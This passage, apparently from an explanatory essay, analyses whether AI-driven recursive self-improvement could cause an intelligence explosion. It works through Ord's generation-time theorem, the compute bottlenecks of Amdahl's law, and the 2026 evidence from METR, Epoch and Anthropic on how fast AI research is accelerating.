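On the other hand, more efficient software lets the same computers run more experiments. Small experiments can also be informative. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Such experiments help only with ideas whose effects change predictably with scale, and it is unclear how many of the important ideas meet that condition.

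Duplicated effort is another reason for caution. The doubling ratio combines λ and β, but the immediate effect of a much larger workforce depends on λ alone. If the number of researchers suddenly rose a thousandfold, research would go 1,000 times faster with λ = 1 but only about 32 times faster with λ = 0.5. No human field has grown that quickly, so history is a poor guide to the effect.

Copies of one AI model might duplicate one another's work more than people do, because they had the same training and may tend to have the same ideas. Solomonoff expected the opposite. He argued that scientists can share their thoughts only through speech and writing, while every part of a large machine could have rapid access to every other part. He therefore thought that multiplying a machine's capacity would multiply its scientific productivity by a much larger factor. This would put λ above 1, which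 Jones's equation does not allow. Solomonoff gave no data for this claim, and his argument applies better to one closely connected machine than to a million separate copies.

The returns also cannot stay the same forever. Any fixed amount of computing power presumably has some best possible software, and as AI systems approached it, further research would achieve less and less. Eth and Davidson see no reason to think this limit lies just above the human level. They expect training the first systems that can automate AI research to take far more computation than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests a lot of room for improvement. But returns could fall below the threshold long before software reached its limit.

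### Efficiency is not intelligence

Most of these estimates measure efficiency, meaning how much computing power a given level of performance requires. If efficiency rises a thousandfold, the same computers can run a thousand times as many AI researchers, but each is no more intelligent. Ord therefore calls this an efficiency explosion or a labor explosion, and says economists have yet to model an actual intelligence explosion.

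He regards the efficiency models as something like a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent and would presumably choose the best mix of the two. This is reasonable as long as the models don't overestimate the returns to improving efficiency.

Intelligence is hard to model directly because it has no agreed scale, and the value of r depends on the scale. Suppose that A grows exponentially, so r is 1. If someone measures the same systems by the logarithm of A, each doubling of A adds the same amount to the score, so growth is linear and r is 0.

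This affects Thorstad's argument from the steady gains in chess, because Elo ratings, the usual measure of chess strength, are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes that it is unclear whether steady or exponential growth is the better description. Thorstad's comparison therefore can't show that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power unless he can justify his choice of scale.

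Using a quantity's logarithm instead of the quantity itself does not affect whether there is a finite-time singularity, because if a quantity grows without limit before some date, so does its logarithm. Other changes of scale do affect it. Ord gives the example of measuring a system by the average time it works before making a mistake. This time becomes infinite if the system reaches 100 per cent reliability, even if reliability has only risen from, say, 99.9 per cent. There is then a singularity on the time scale, but the system has only stopped making mistakes at one kind of task and might still be unable to do any other.

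## How long does each round of improvement take?

In practice, AI improves in rounds. A company trains a model, uses it for research, and uses the results to train a better one. The usual equations for an intelligence explosion instead treat improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately helped to produce the next. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, calls the length of one round the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. He argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a finite-time singularity depends more on how quickly the rounds get shorter than on how much each one achieves.

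### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Ord begins with continuous growth. Most models make the rate of improvement proportional to a power of capability, A^r, and in those models any growth faster than exponential becomes infinite on a definite date. Ord lets the rate be any function f(A) that stays above zero. A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), so the climb from a starting level A₀ to infinity takes

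total time = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

A singularity occurs exactly when this total time is finite. If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the total is 1. If f(A) = A, every doubling takes the same time, so the total is infinite.

Some functions lie between these two. Ord's main example is

dA/dt = A log A

If we measure time in years and start at A = 2, the first doubling takes about eight months, the second about five, and the third about three and a half. Growth is faster than exponential, but the doubling times shrink so slowly that their sum has no limit, so A never becomes infinite. The first thousand doublings take about seven years and the first million about fourteen.

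Growth could follow this equation if A were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive, in proportion to log A, as the others' discoveries accumulated. Kurzweil had earlier preferred the same equation because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord accepts that few functions fall into this gap, and that duplicated effort or scarcer ideas could easily push growth out of it.

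Accelerating growth alone doesn't show that a singularity is coming. Suppose an AI system's capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, and the monthly rate kept rising by ten points. Capability would never become infinite, though many people would expect a singularity from the first three months' figures.

### Why the rounds must get shorter

When improvement comes in rounds, a singularity is much harder to reach. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date, however large the gains. For example, if capability starts at 2 and each round takes six months and squares it, then after five years and ten rounds it is a number with 309 digits.

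Ord proves that growth in rounds reaches a singularity if and only if it meets two conditions:

- The generation times shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite.
- The gains add up to more than any finite amount.

A process that fails one condition has no singularity, however easily it meets the other. If the nth round takes 1/n months, the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if each round multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 months instead, infinitely many rounds fit into about 101 months, and there is a singularity even if the nth round adds only 1/n to A. But after 50 months this second process would have added only about 69 to A, while the first would have passed that level within a few months. A process without a singularity can therefore be much faster than one with a singularity for as long as matters in practice.

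### A floor of three months

In the simplified version of Ray Solomonoff's speed explosion, the first doubling takes 24 months and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. This version meets both conditions. The table shows what happens if no doubling can take less than three months.

| Months | Speed without a floor | Speed with a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 2 |
| 36 | 4 | 4 |
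| 42 | 8 | 8 |
| 45 | 16 | 16 |
| 48 | Infinite | 32 |
| 60 | – | 512 |

The two versions are identical for 45 months, so nobody could tell them apart from the curve up to then. After that, the version with a floor grows exponentially, which is still very fast at sixteenfold a year. If speed had kept doubling every two years, it would have risen less than sixfold in the same five years.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds of improvement can become arbitrarily short. An AI agent might already take only seconds to rewrite its scaffold, the program that gives the underlying model its tools and instructions. But a better scaffold improves only a small part of the system, and Ord expects the gains to run out quickly unless the model changes too. Better training methods take months to have an effect, and replacing the technology that prints the most advanced chips could take decades.

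### The phases of an explosion

If there is a floor on generation time, Ord expects an explosion to go through four phases:

1. People do all the research, and capability grows exponentially.
2. AI does more and more of the work, so the rounds get shorter and the growth rate rises. Growth is now faster than exponential.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length. If each still raises capability by the same proportion, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate.
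4. Capability approaches a limit and levels off.

Improvement could stop far below the highest intelligence that physics allows. Silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data might each limit it, or the first systems might have weaknesses that they can't overcome.

Ord thinks self-improvement can be dangerous even without a singularity. If AI only made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress, and safety research and public debate might not speed up as much. A company three months ahead of its rival would also have a lead equal to 30 months of progress at the old pace, which could let it take everything.

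### What the curve would measure

Nobody can yet plot these phases for intelligence itself, because people disagree about what to measure. Ord gives the example of Chollet, who thinks intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently. On that view, if two systems reach the same level at a skill, the one that needed less data to learn it is more intelligent.

People who rank AI systems in the same order could still disagree about how fast the systems are improving, because they could score them on different scales. For example, when a chess program's Elo rating rises steadily, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially.

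Another popular measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Ord points out that this measure, like the average time between mistakes, could become infinite if a system became perfectly reliable at the routine computer work in the test, even if the system still lacked creativity or could not keep learning.

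Generation time is easier to agree on because it is just a number of days. Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report how long each round takes.

### The work that machines don't speed up

The minimum length of a round depends on its slowest parts. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl described the limit this puts on computers with many processors, and his reasoning applies equally well to research. If machines do a share p of the work s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, then

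overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

However fast the machines become, the speed-up can never exceed 1 / (1 − p), which the last column of the table shows.

| Share automated | Machines 10 times as fast | Machines 100 times as fast | Machines instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The last few per cent matter most, because automating 99 per cent of the work instead of 90 raises the cap on the speed-up tenfold. Amdahl's law assumes that the remaining work stays the same, but a company with very fast machines would try to reorganize its research so that less of it had to wait. Even a cap of ten allows the tenfold speed-up that worries Ord.

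In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) find a similar limit in the algorithms. They expect AI to be much better at improving some parts of a system than others, causing "growth spurts" that later stall. If training needs two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper, the total cost falls by just under half. Progress then stops until AI can improve the other process too. Some parts also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses a chip at 50 per cent efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of network.

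### Can researchers replace computing power?

Experiments may be the hardest part to speed up because they need computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how much researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, for instance by choosing experiments more carefully.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other. If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to computing power, and companies respond by using 2 per cent more computing power per researcher, the elasticity is 2. When it is above 1, adding AI researchers can keep speeding up research on the same computers. When it is below 1, the fixed supply of computers limits research effort, however many AI researchers are added. An intelligence explosion would then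 be possible only if ideas became so much easier to find as software improved that human researchers could cause one by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

They studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They collected staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and estimates of the computing power used for training, then worked out the elasticity in two ways. One version of their model uses all the computing power available for research, and the other uses the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest training runs. The table shows the results, including checks with different data.

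| What the model counts | Main result | From 2020 only | DeepMind only | Different compute prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All research computing power | 2.58 | 1.49 | 2.30 | 0.89 |
| Near-full-size experiments | −0.10 | −0.77 | −0.01 | −0.13 |

A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

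The two versions give different results because calculations became cheaper while full-size experiments became more expensive. If the price of a calculation falls to a tenth and the largest training run grows a hundredfold, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much. Companies bought far more computing power per employee as its price fell, which suggests they were substituting it for people. But the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages, and companies kept paying for them, which suggests they needed both computing power and people.

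The data are too weak to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. As a result, the second version treats the number of full-size experiments as constant, although it is supposed to measure how much that number matters. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite a different estimate, that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10 per cent. If the assumed ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, the elasticities would not change, but if the true ratio shifted over the decade, both could be distorted.

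Whitfill and Wu say their results are qualitatively similar in all the checks. However, using different compute prices changes the first elasticity to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1 but too close to it to tell which side the true value is on. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

### Cheaper and smaller experiments

Even if computing power limits the speed of research, the limit might be high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the same kind of formula to estimate how much faster software could improve with unlimited AI researchers and no extra computers. If the formula gives researchers and computing power equal weight, the estimate depends only on the elasticity.

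| Elasticity | Maximum speed, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 or more | No maximum |

Estimates from the wider economy imply a maximum between about 2 and 100, and one for American manufacturing implies about 6. Forethought considers anything below 10 implausible for AI research. In the economic studies, the ratio of workers to equipment typically varied by only about a factor of two, while an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, and provide little evidence about the effect of smarter or faster ones. AI researchers can run smaller experiments or stop unpromising ones early, options with no real equivalent in a washing machine factory. These are good reasons to distrust the low maximums, but the figure of 10 is itself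 an informed judgment, based partly on conversations with AI researchers.

More efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. A skeptic can reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs matter, and those runs grow too. Forethought answers that the largest runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computing power, so the number of near-full-size experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, yet progress in algorithms has not slowed. This counts strongly against the idea that progress requires a steady supply of full-size experiments. It is weaker evidence about a future with fixed hardware, because total computing power and the number of researchers both rose throughout that decade.

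Forethought tentatively concludes that limited computing power probably wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion in its early stages but could do so later. It estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that better software alone could, within a year, have the same effect as a 100,000-fold increase in training computation.

### Training runs

A leading model takes about three months to train. Developers can shorten this by using efficiency gains to finish sooner instead of to train a better model. If training becomes twice as efficient, they can produce an equally capable model in half the time, provided they can divide the work among enough chips.

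Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that, after full automation, software would double in quality about five times before the pace of software research doubled. Halving the training time as well would take a sixth doubling, so retraining would make acceleration take only about 20 per cent longer. The delay would be much greater in the most extreme scenarios. If a single doubling of software quality were enough to double the pace of research, retraining would raise the number of doublings needed from one to two.

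A simulation by Forethought gave longer delays because it assumed that full automation arrives suddenly, while training still takes 100 days. In one case, capability became infinite after 5 months when the simulation left out retraining, and after 16 months when it included retraining. Starting with a 30-day training run reduced the 16 months to 10.

By Ord's theorem, training time would have to shrink towards zero for complete rounds of retraining to reach infinity. Halving a 100-day run ten times would cut it to less than two and a half hours, and there is no evidence that anyone could train a leading model that quickly. The simulation is therefore more useful for estimating delay than for forecasting where the process ends.

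Training time also matters for the estimate by Chan and colleagues that progress could be ten times faster about 17 months after full automation. They calculate that this would take nine doublings of software quality, the last in about two weeks, but they leave out training time. Only five three-month training runs fit into 17 months. To keep to that schedule, developers would have to get more than one doubling from many of the runs, shorten the runs or find improvements that need no retraining.

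Developers can already make several improvements of the last kind. They can give a finished model better tools and instructions, train it a little further, or make it cheaper to run. They can use each improvement almost at once, but it is still unclear how much they can improve a model this way.

Better models may also need better training data, and people can't provide examples of work beyond human ability. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that AI systems would have to create the data themselves and that doing so would slow an intelligence explosion. It argues that this need would not stop one, because models can already learn to outperform people through trial and error.

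### Chips and physical experiments

Each round of hardware improvement takes much longer. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes between improvements in software, chip technology and chip production. Software has the shortest delays, and chip production has the longest because increasing it requires new factories. If a factory takes three years to build, only three complete rounds fit into a decade, however quickly AI designs the next factory. AI-controlled robots might shorten construction, but companies would first have to build the robots. Meanwhile, software running on existing computers could keep improving.

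Outside computing, a round may have to wait for cells to grow, materials to arrive or a regulator to approve a test. Chan and colleagues accept that, because of such delays, even AI systems that surpass people generally might not speed up technology much. They also warn that the delays would affect dangers and defenses unequally. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine.

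## How much of AI research do machines now do?

AI companies already use their own systems to write code and run experiments, so we can compare some claims about self-improvement with figures from inside a laboratory. Three measures need not rise together: the share of the work that AI does, the length of task it can manage, and the pace at which AI systems improve. If AI wrote all of a company's code but each experiment still took a month, AI would do a large share of the work, yet the pace might hardly change. An intelligence explosion requires AI's own work to increase the pace, which is the hardest of the three to measure.

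### Code, and research that Claude "leads"

*When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026), an essay for Anthropic, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its working software in May 2026. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Code is a poor measure of research, though. An engineer who produces 800 lines instead of 100 hasn't necessarily achieved more, and Anthropic says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The share of code written by machines is also hard to interpret. Compilers, which translate programmers' instructions into machine code, have written nearly all of it for decades, but nobody credits them with the programming. Someone still has to decide what to build and whether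 the result is right.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a more direct measure of Claude's part in research. It estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That figure is for August, up from under 1 per cent in February. It counts work at a level the company calls AL4, in which Claude leads and people supervise, and excludes work in which Claude only assists.

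Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, which may be too generous to Claude. But if the same model rated both months in the same way, this bias would distort the level more than the rise. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend and concluded that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that research could be close to fully automated by the end of that year. This is a lot to infer from six months of growth. A share can't exceed 100 per cent, so the curve has to flatten, and its early part doesn't show where that will happen.

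Even if the figure of 26 per cent is correct, it would not explain a large speed-up. If it refers to working time, and Claude did that share instantly while the rest took as long as before, Amdahl's law implies that research would go only 1.35 times as fast. If Anthropic has sped up by much more than that, most of the gain must come from Claude's help with work that people still lead.

### OpenAI's research intern

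On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities.

Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention. An intervention could be a one-line correction or an hour of repairs, and the figure doesn't distinguish between them. It also excludes failed tasks, so it doesn't show how often the agents failed despite help.

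OpenAI's next goal is an automated researcher by March 2028. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes OpenAI as saying it is "making strong progress" towards this. Unlike an intern, who is given tasks, a researcher must also decide which questions are worth asking and when an answer is good enough.

Kirgis and colleagues tested some of this independently in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers connected with NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, produced a similar result on one of the papers, so the failure was not unique to Claude.

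The agents' engineering was therefore not enough to produce research that experts accepted. This fits the distinction many of Field and colleagues' interviewees made between having good ideas and carrying them out. But the test was small. The judges had answered the same questions themselves and may have been hard on a different approach, and we don't know how often they would have rejected another human team's attempt. Newer models have since come out.

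### How long a task AI can manage

The best-known figures on task length come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. It calculates a model's time horizon as follows:

1. METR estimates how long each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, takes a skilled person.
2. The model attempts the tasks, and METR records which ones it completes.
3. METR fits a curve to the results. The chance of success normally falls as tasks get longer.
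4. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

Favaro and Clark give horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. They say horizons have been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months in an earlier period. If the trend continued, in 2027 AI systems could do tasks that take a person weeks.

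We can learn little about acceleration from these three models, because revising one figure changes the trend. The horizon's measured growth was 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second, which implies a slowdown. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gives a figure of 60 minutes for Sonnet 3.7. If we use that figure and leave the other two unchanged, the gains are 15-fold and 12-fold, which is close to a steady rate.

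Estimates of the doubling time have also changed. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on an earlier update, notes that METR first suspected faster growth from only six data points, and that newer models then gave a doubling time of about three and a half months. At that rate the horizon would grow about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold if it doubled every seven months. METR's January update put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In March METR corrected part of its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Later estimates by other groups were about four months.

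Horizons have grown faster since 2024, but it is less clear that their growth sped up again in 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd finds that Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at a 50 per cent success rate, but well within the margin of error, and was on the trend or just below it at 80 per cent.

After that, METR's test had too few very long tasks to measure newer models reliably. METR reported only that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it evaluated in March 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it calls any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks both shorter and longer than that. If only five tasks were in the relevant range, one extra success would change the measured rate by 20 percentage points. Todd used Mythos's scores on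 other tests to estimate a horizon of about 40 hours, which is longer than METR's longest task, at 30 hours.

A 50 per cent horizon is also a poor measure of reliability. Todd estimates that Mythos's horizon at an 80 per cent success rate is about six hours, far less than 40. If a project needs ten steps to go right in a row, a system that succeeds at each step half the time will finish about one project in a thousand. A system that succeeds 80 per cent of the time will finish about one in nine. Agents that can check their work and try again will do better, which is one reason well-defined tasks suit them.

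Longer horizons allow AI to do more research, but they aren't evidence that AI has made research faster. Horizons were already doubling every seven months when AI did almost none of the research.

### The industry's pace

Epoch AI measures the pace of AI progress across the industry with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale to compare models tested on different ones. The table gives the scores of some leading models.

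| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. Epoch later estimated a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. Between GPT-5 and Astra, the rate was about 16 points a year. The industry's progress therefore sped up in 2024 and has kept roughly the same pace since.

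AI labor can hardly explain why the pace of AI progress nearly doubled in 2024. At Anthropic, at least, Claude was still writing only a few per cent of the code. The reasoning models that appeared that year are a likelier cause. Progress can therefore speed up this much without any feedback loop.

The same models may gain a constant number of points each year on an index while their time horizon doubles every four months, so it is safer to check whether a measure has departed from its own earlier trend.

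### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, its staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models, figures on staff and training computation, and records of how much the company used AI.

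The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR had not expected this, because it thought diminishing returns and dependence on computing power made a marked acceleration unlikely unless something else had grown remarkably. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

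The result depends on which models one counts. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models can see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Anthropic had previously reported a speed-up of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a document on the model's testing. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes models Anthropic hasn't released. There are three of these, and the latest finished training in September or October.

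Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores give values from 1.1 to 2.9. The table lists the main estimates.

| Source of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card, according to Mowshowitz | At least 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR, with Anthropic's unreleased models | 1.9 |
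| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR, range across methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |

METR suggests two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case Anthropic's curve would be the better guide to real progress. The lower figure is easier to reconcile with Epoch's index, which shows little change of pace across the industry. But Epoch can't score models that companies keep to themselves, so one laboratory could speed up for some months before the index showed it.

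METR also warns that the scores come mostly from tasks whose answers are easy to check, and it is unsure how far the acceleration extends to messier work. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with easily checked tasks, so a doubling on those tasks is compatible with their forecast of growth spurts that later stall.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR admits the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised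 a report with the company's analysis.

METR took no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free. Anthropic had mixed incentives. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like fast progress, but a finding that AI had doubled the pace of its progress would commit it to stronger safeguards.

### Is AI the cause?

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's use of computing power was growing, but no faster than before. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI now accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, and that other causes mattered more in late 2025. Most of the reasoning behind this estimate is redacted.

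The employees' own estimates are much higher. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treats this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers.

There are good reasons to distrust such answers. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticized a staff survey for its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them. In an experiment METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they were allowed to use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the experiment is weak evidence of how useful they are now, but people may be no better at judging their usefulness.

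An accurate report of a 12-fold speedup from AI could still fit a company that has only doubled its speed. If AI made people 12 times faster at 55 per cent of their work and no faster at the rest, they would finish everything about twice as fast. Some of the 12-fold gain may also go into work nobody would have bothered to do before.

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. According to McCandlish's summary, METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. Recursive self-improvement in the broad sense is therefore under way at Anthropic, but the company's models are still some distance from designing their successors alone.

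### Whether Anthropic has passed its own threshold

It matters to Anthropic whether the number is just below or just above two, because its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for when it needs stronger safeguards, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold if progress is, or is expected to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the automation of research is a plausible cause.

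Anthropic's public risk report of August said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under two and said that this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

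In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling of speed due to AI. This finding and METR's can both be true, though they seem to conflict. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, then AI has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8, which is short of a doubling.

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version. She thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because the policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause of the doubling. By early November the company had told prospective investors that it might meet the threshold imminently. Even on her reading of the policy, one reason for doubt is that Anthropic's rate of progress from 2023 to 2025 may, according to METR, have been unusually low. If so, twice that rate might not be twice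 the fastest sustained rate.

### One step or a continuing rise

A single doubling in the pace of AI research amounts to an intelligence explosion only if the gains compound. Cotra writes that if they do, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The past year's results don't show whether Anthropic's pace took a single step up or is still rising. Suppose two companies were working at the same pace in October 2025. One doubled its pace that month and then held it steady, while the other's pace rose evenly to three times the old level over the following year. The table shows each company's total progress since October 2025, measured in years of progress at the old pace, if the second company's pace keeps rising at the same rate.

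| Date | Pace doubled once | Pace keeps rising |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| October 2026 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| April 2027 | 3.0 | 3.75 |
| October 2027 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

By October 2026, both have made two years' worth of progress at the old rate in one year. Up to then, the gap between them is never more than about three months of progress at that rate, which differences between individual models could easily hide. By October 2027, the gap would be obvious.

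Most of the other evidence is just as ambiguous. We would expect AI's share of code and research to rise early in an explosion, but also if AI were becoming a standard tool whose benefits level off once everyone uses it. Time horizons could keep doubling at a constant rate in either case. The steady rise of Epoch's index doesn't rule out an explosion either, because growth can look steady before it accelerates, and the most advanced models may be missing from the data.

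METR found no sign that shortages of computing power, data or new ideas would stop further progress in the next 12 months. This is only weak evidence against a slowdown, because obstacles are harder to spot in advance and METR isn't confident in its present view of the bottlenecks, which changed several times as it received more information.

Some evidence supports the other side. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam looked for the effects of a feedback loop in published results. In his reading, the scores of OpenAI's models on real research tasks were flat, when they should have risen if each generation were becoming a much better researcher. This reasoning depends on the tasks being a fair sample of the work that speeds up a laboratory. Models could fail at complete research problems and still save people a great deal of time on parts of those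 problems. Naam was also writing about a different company, before METR published its findings.

METR's estimate covers only the change in pace, and the company figures needed to measure the strength of the loop itself are mostly secret. Without those figures, the most useful evidence would be the scores of Anthropic's next few models on the same index, as long as training computation does not start growing faster. If the pace stays near twice the old one, the acceleration of 2025 was probably a single step. If it reaches three or four times the old pace while AI takes over more of the research, that would be much stronger evidence of compounding.
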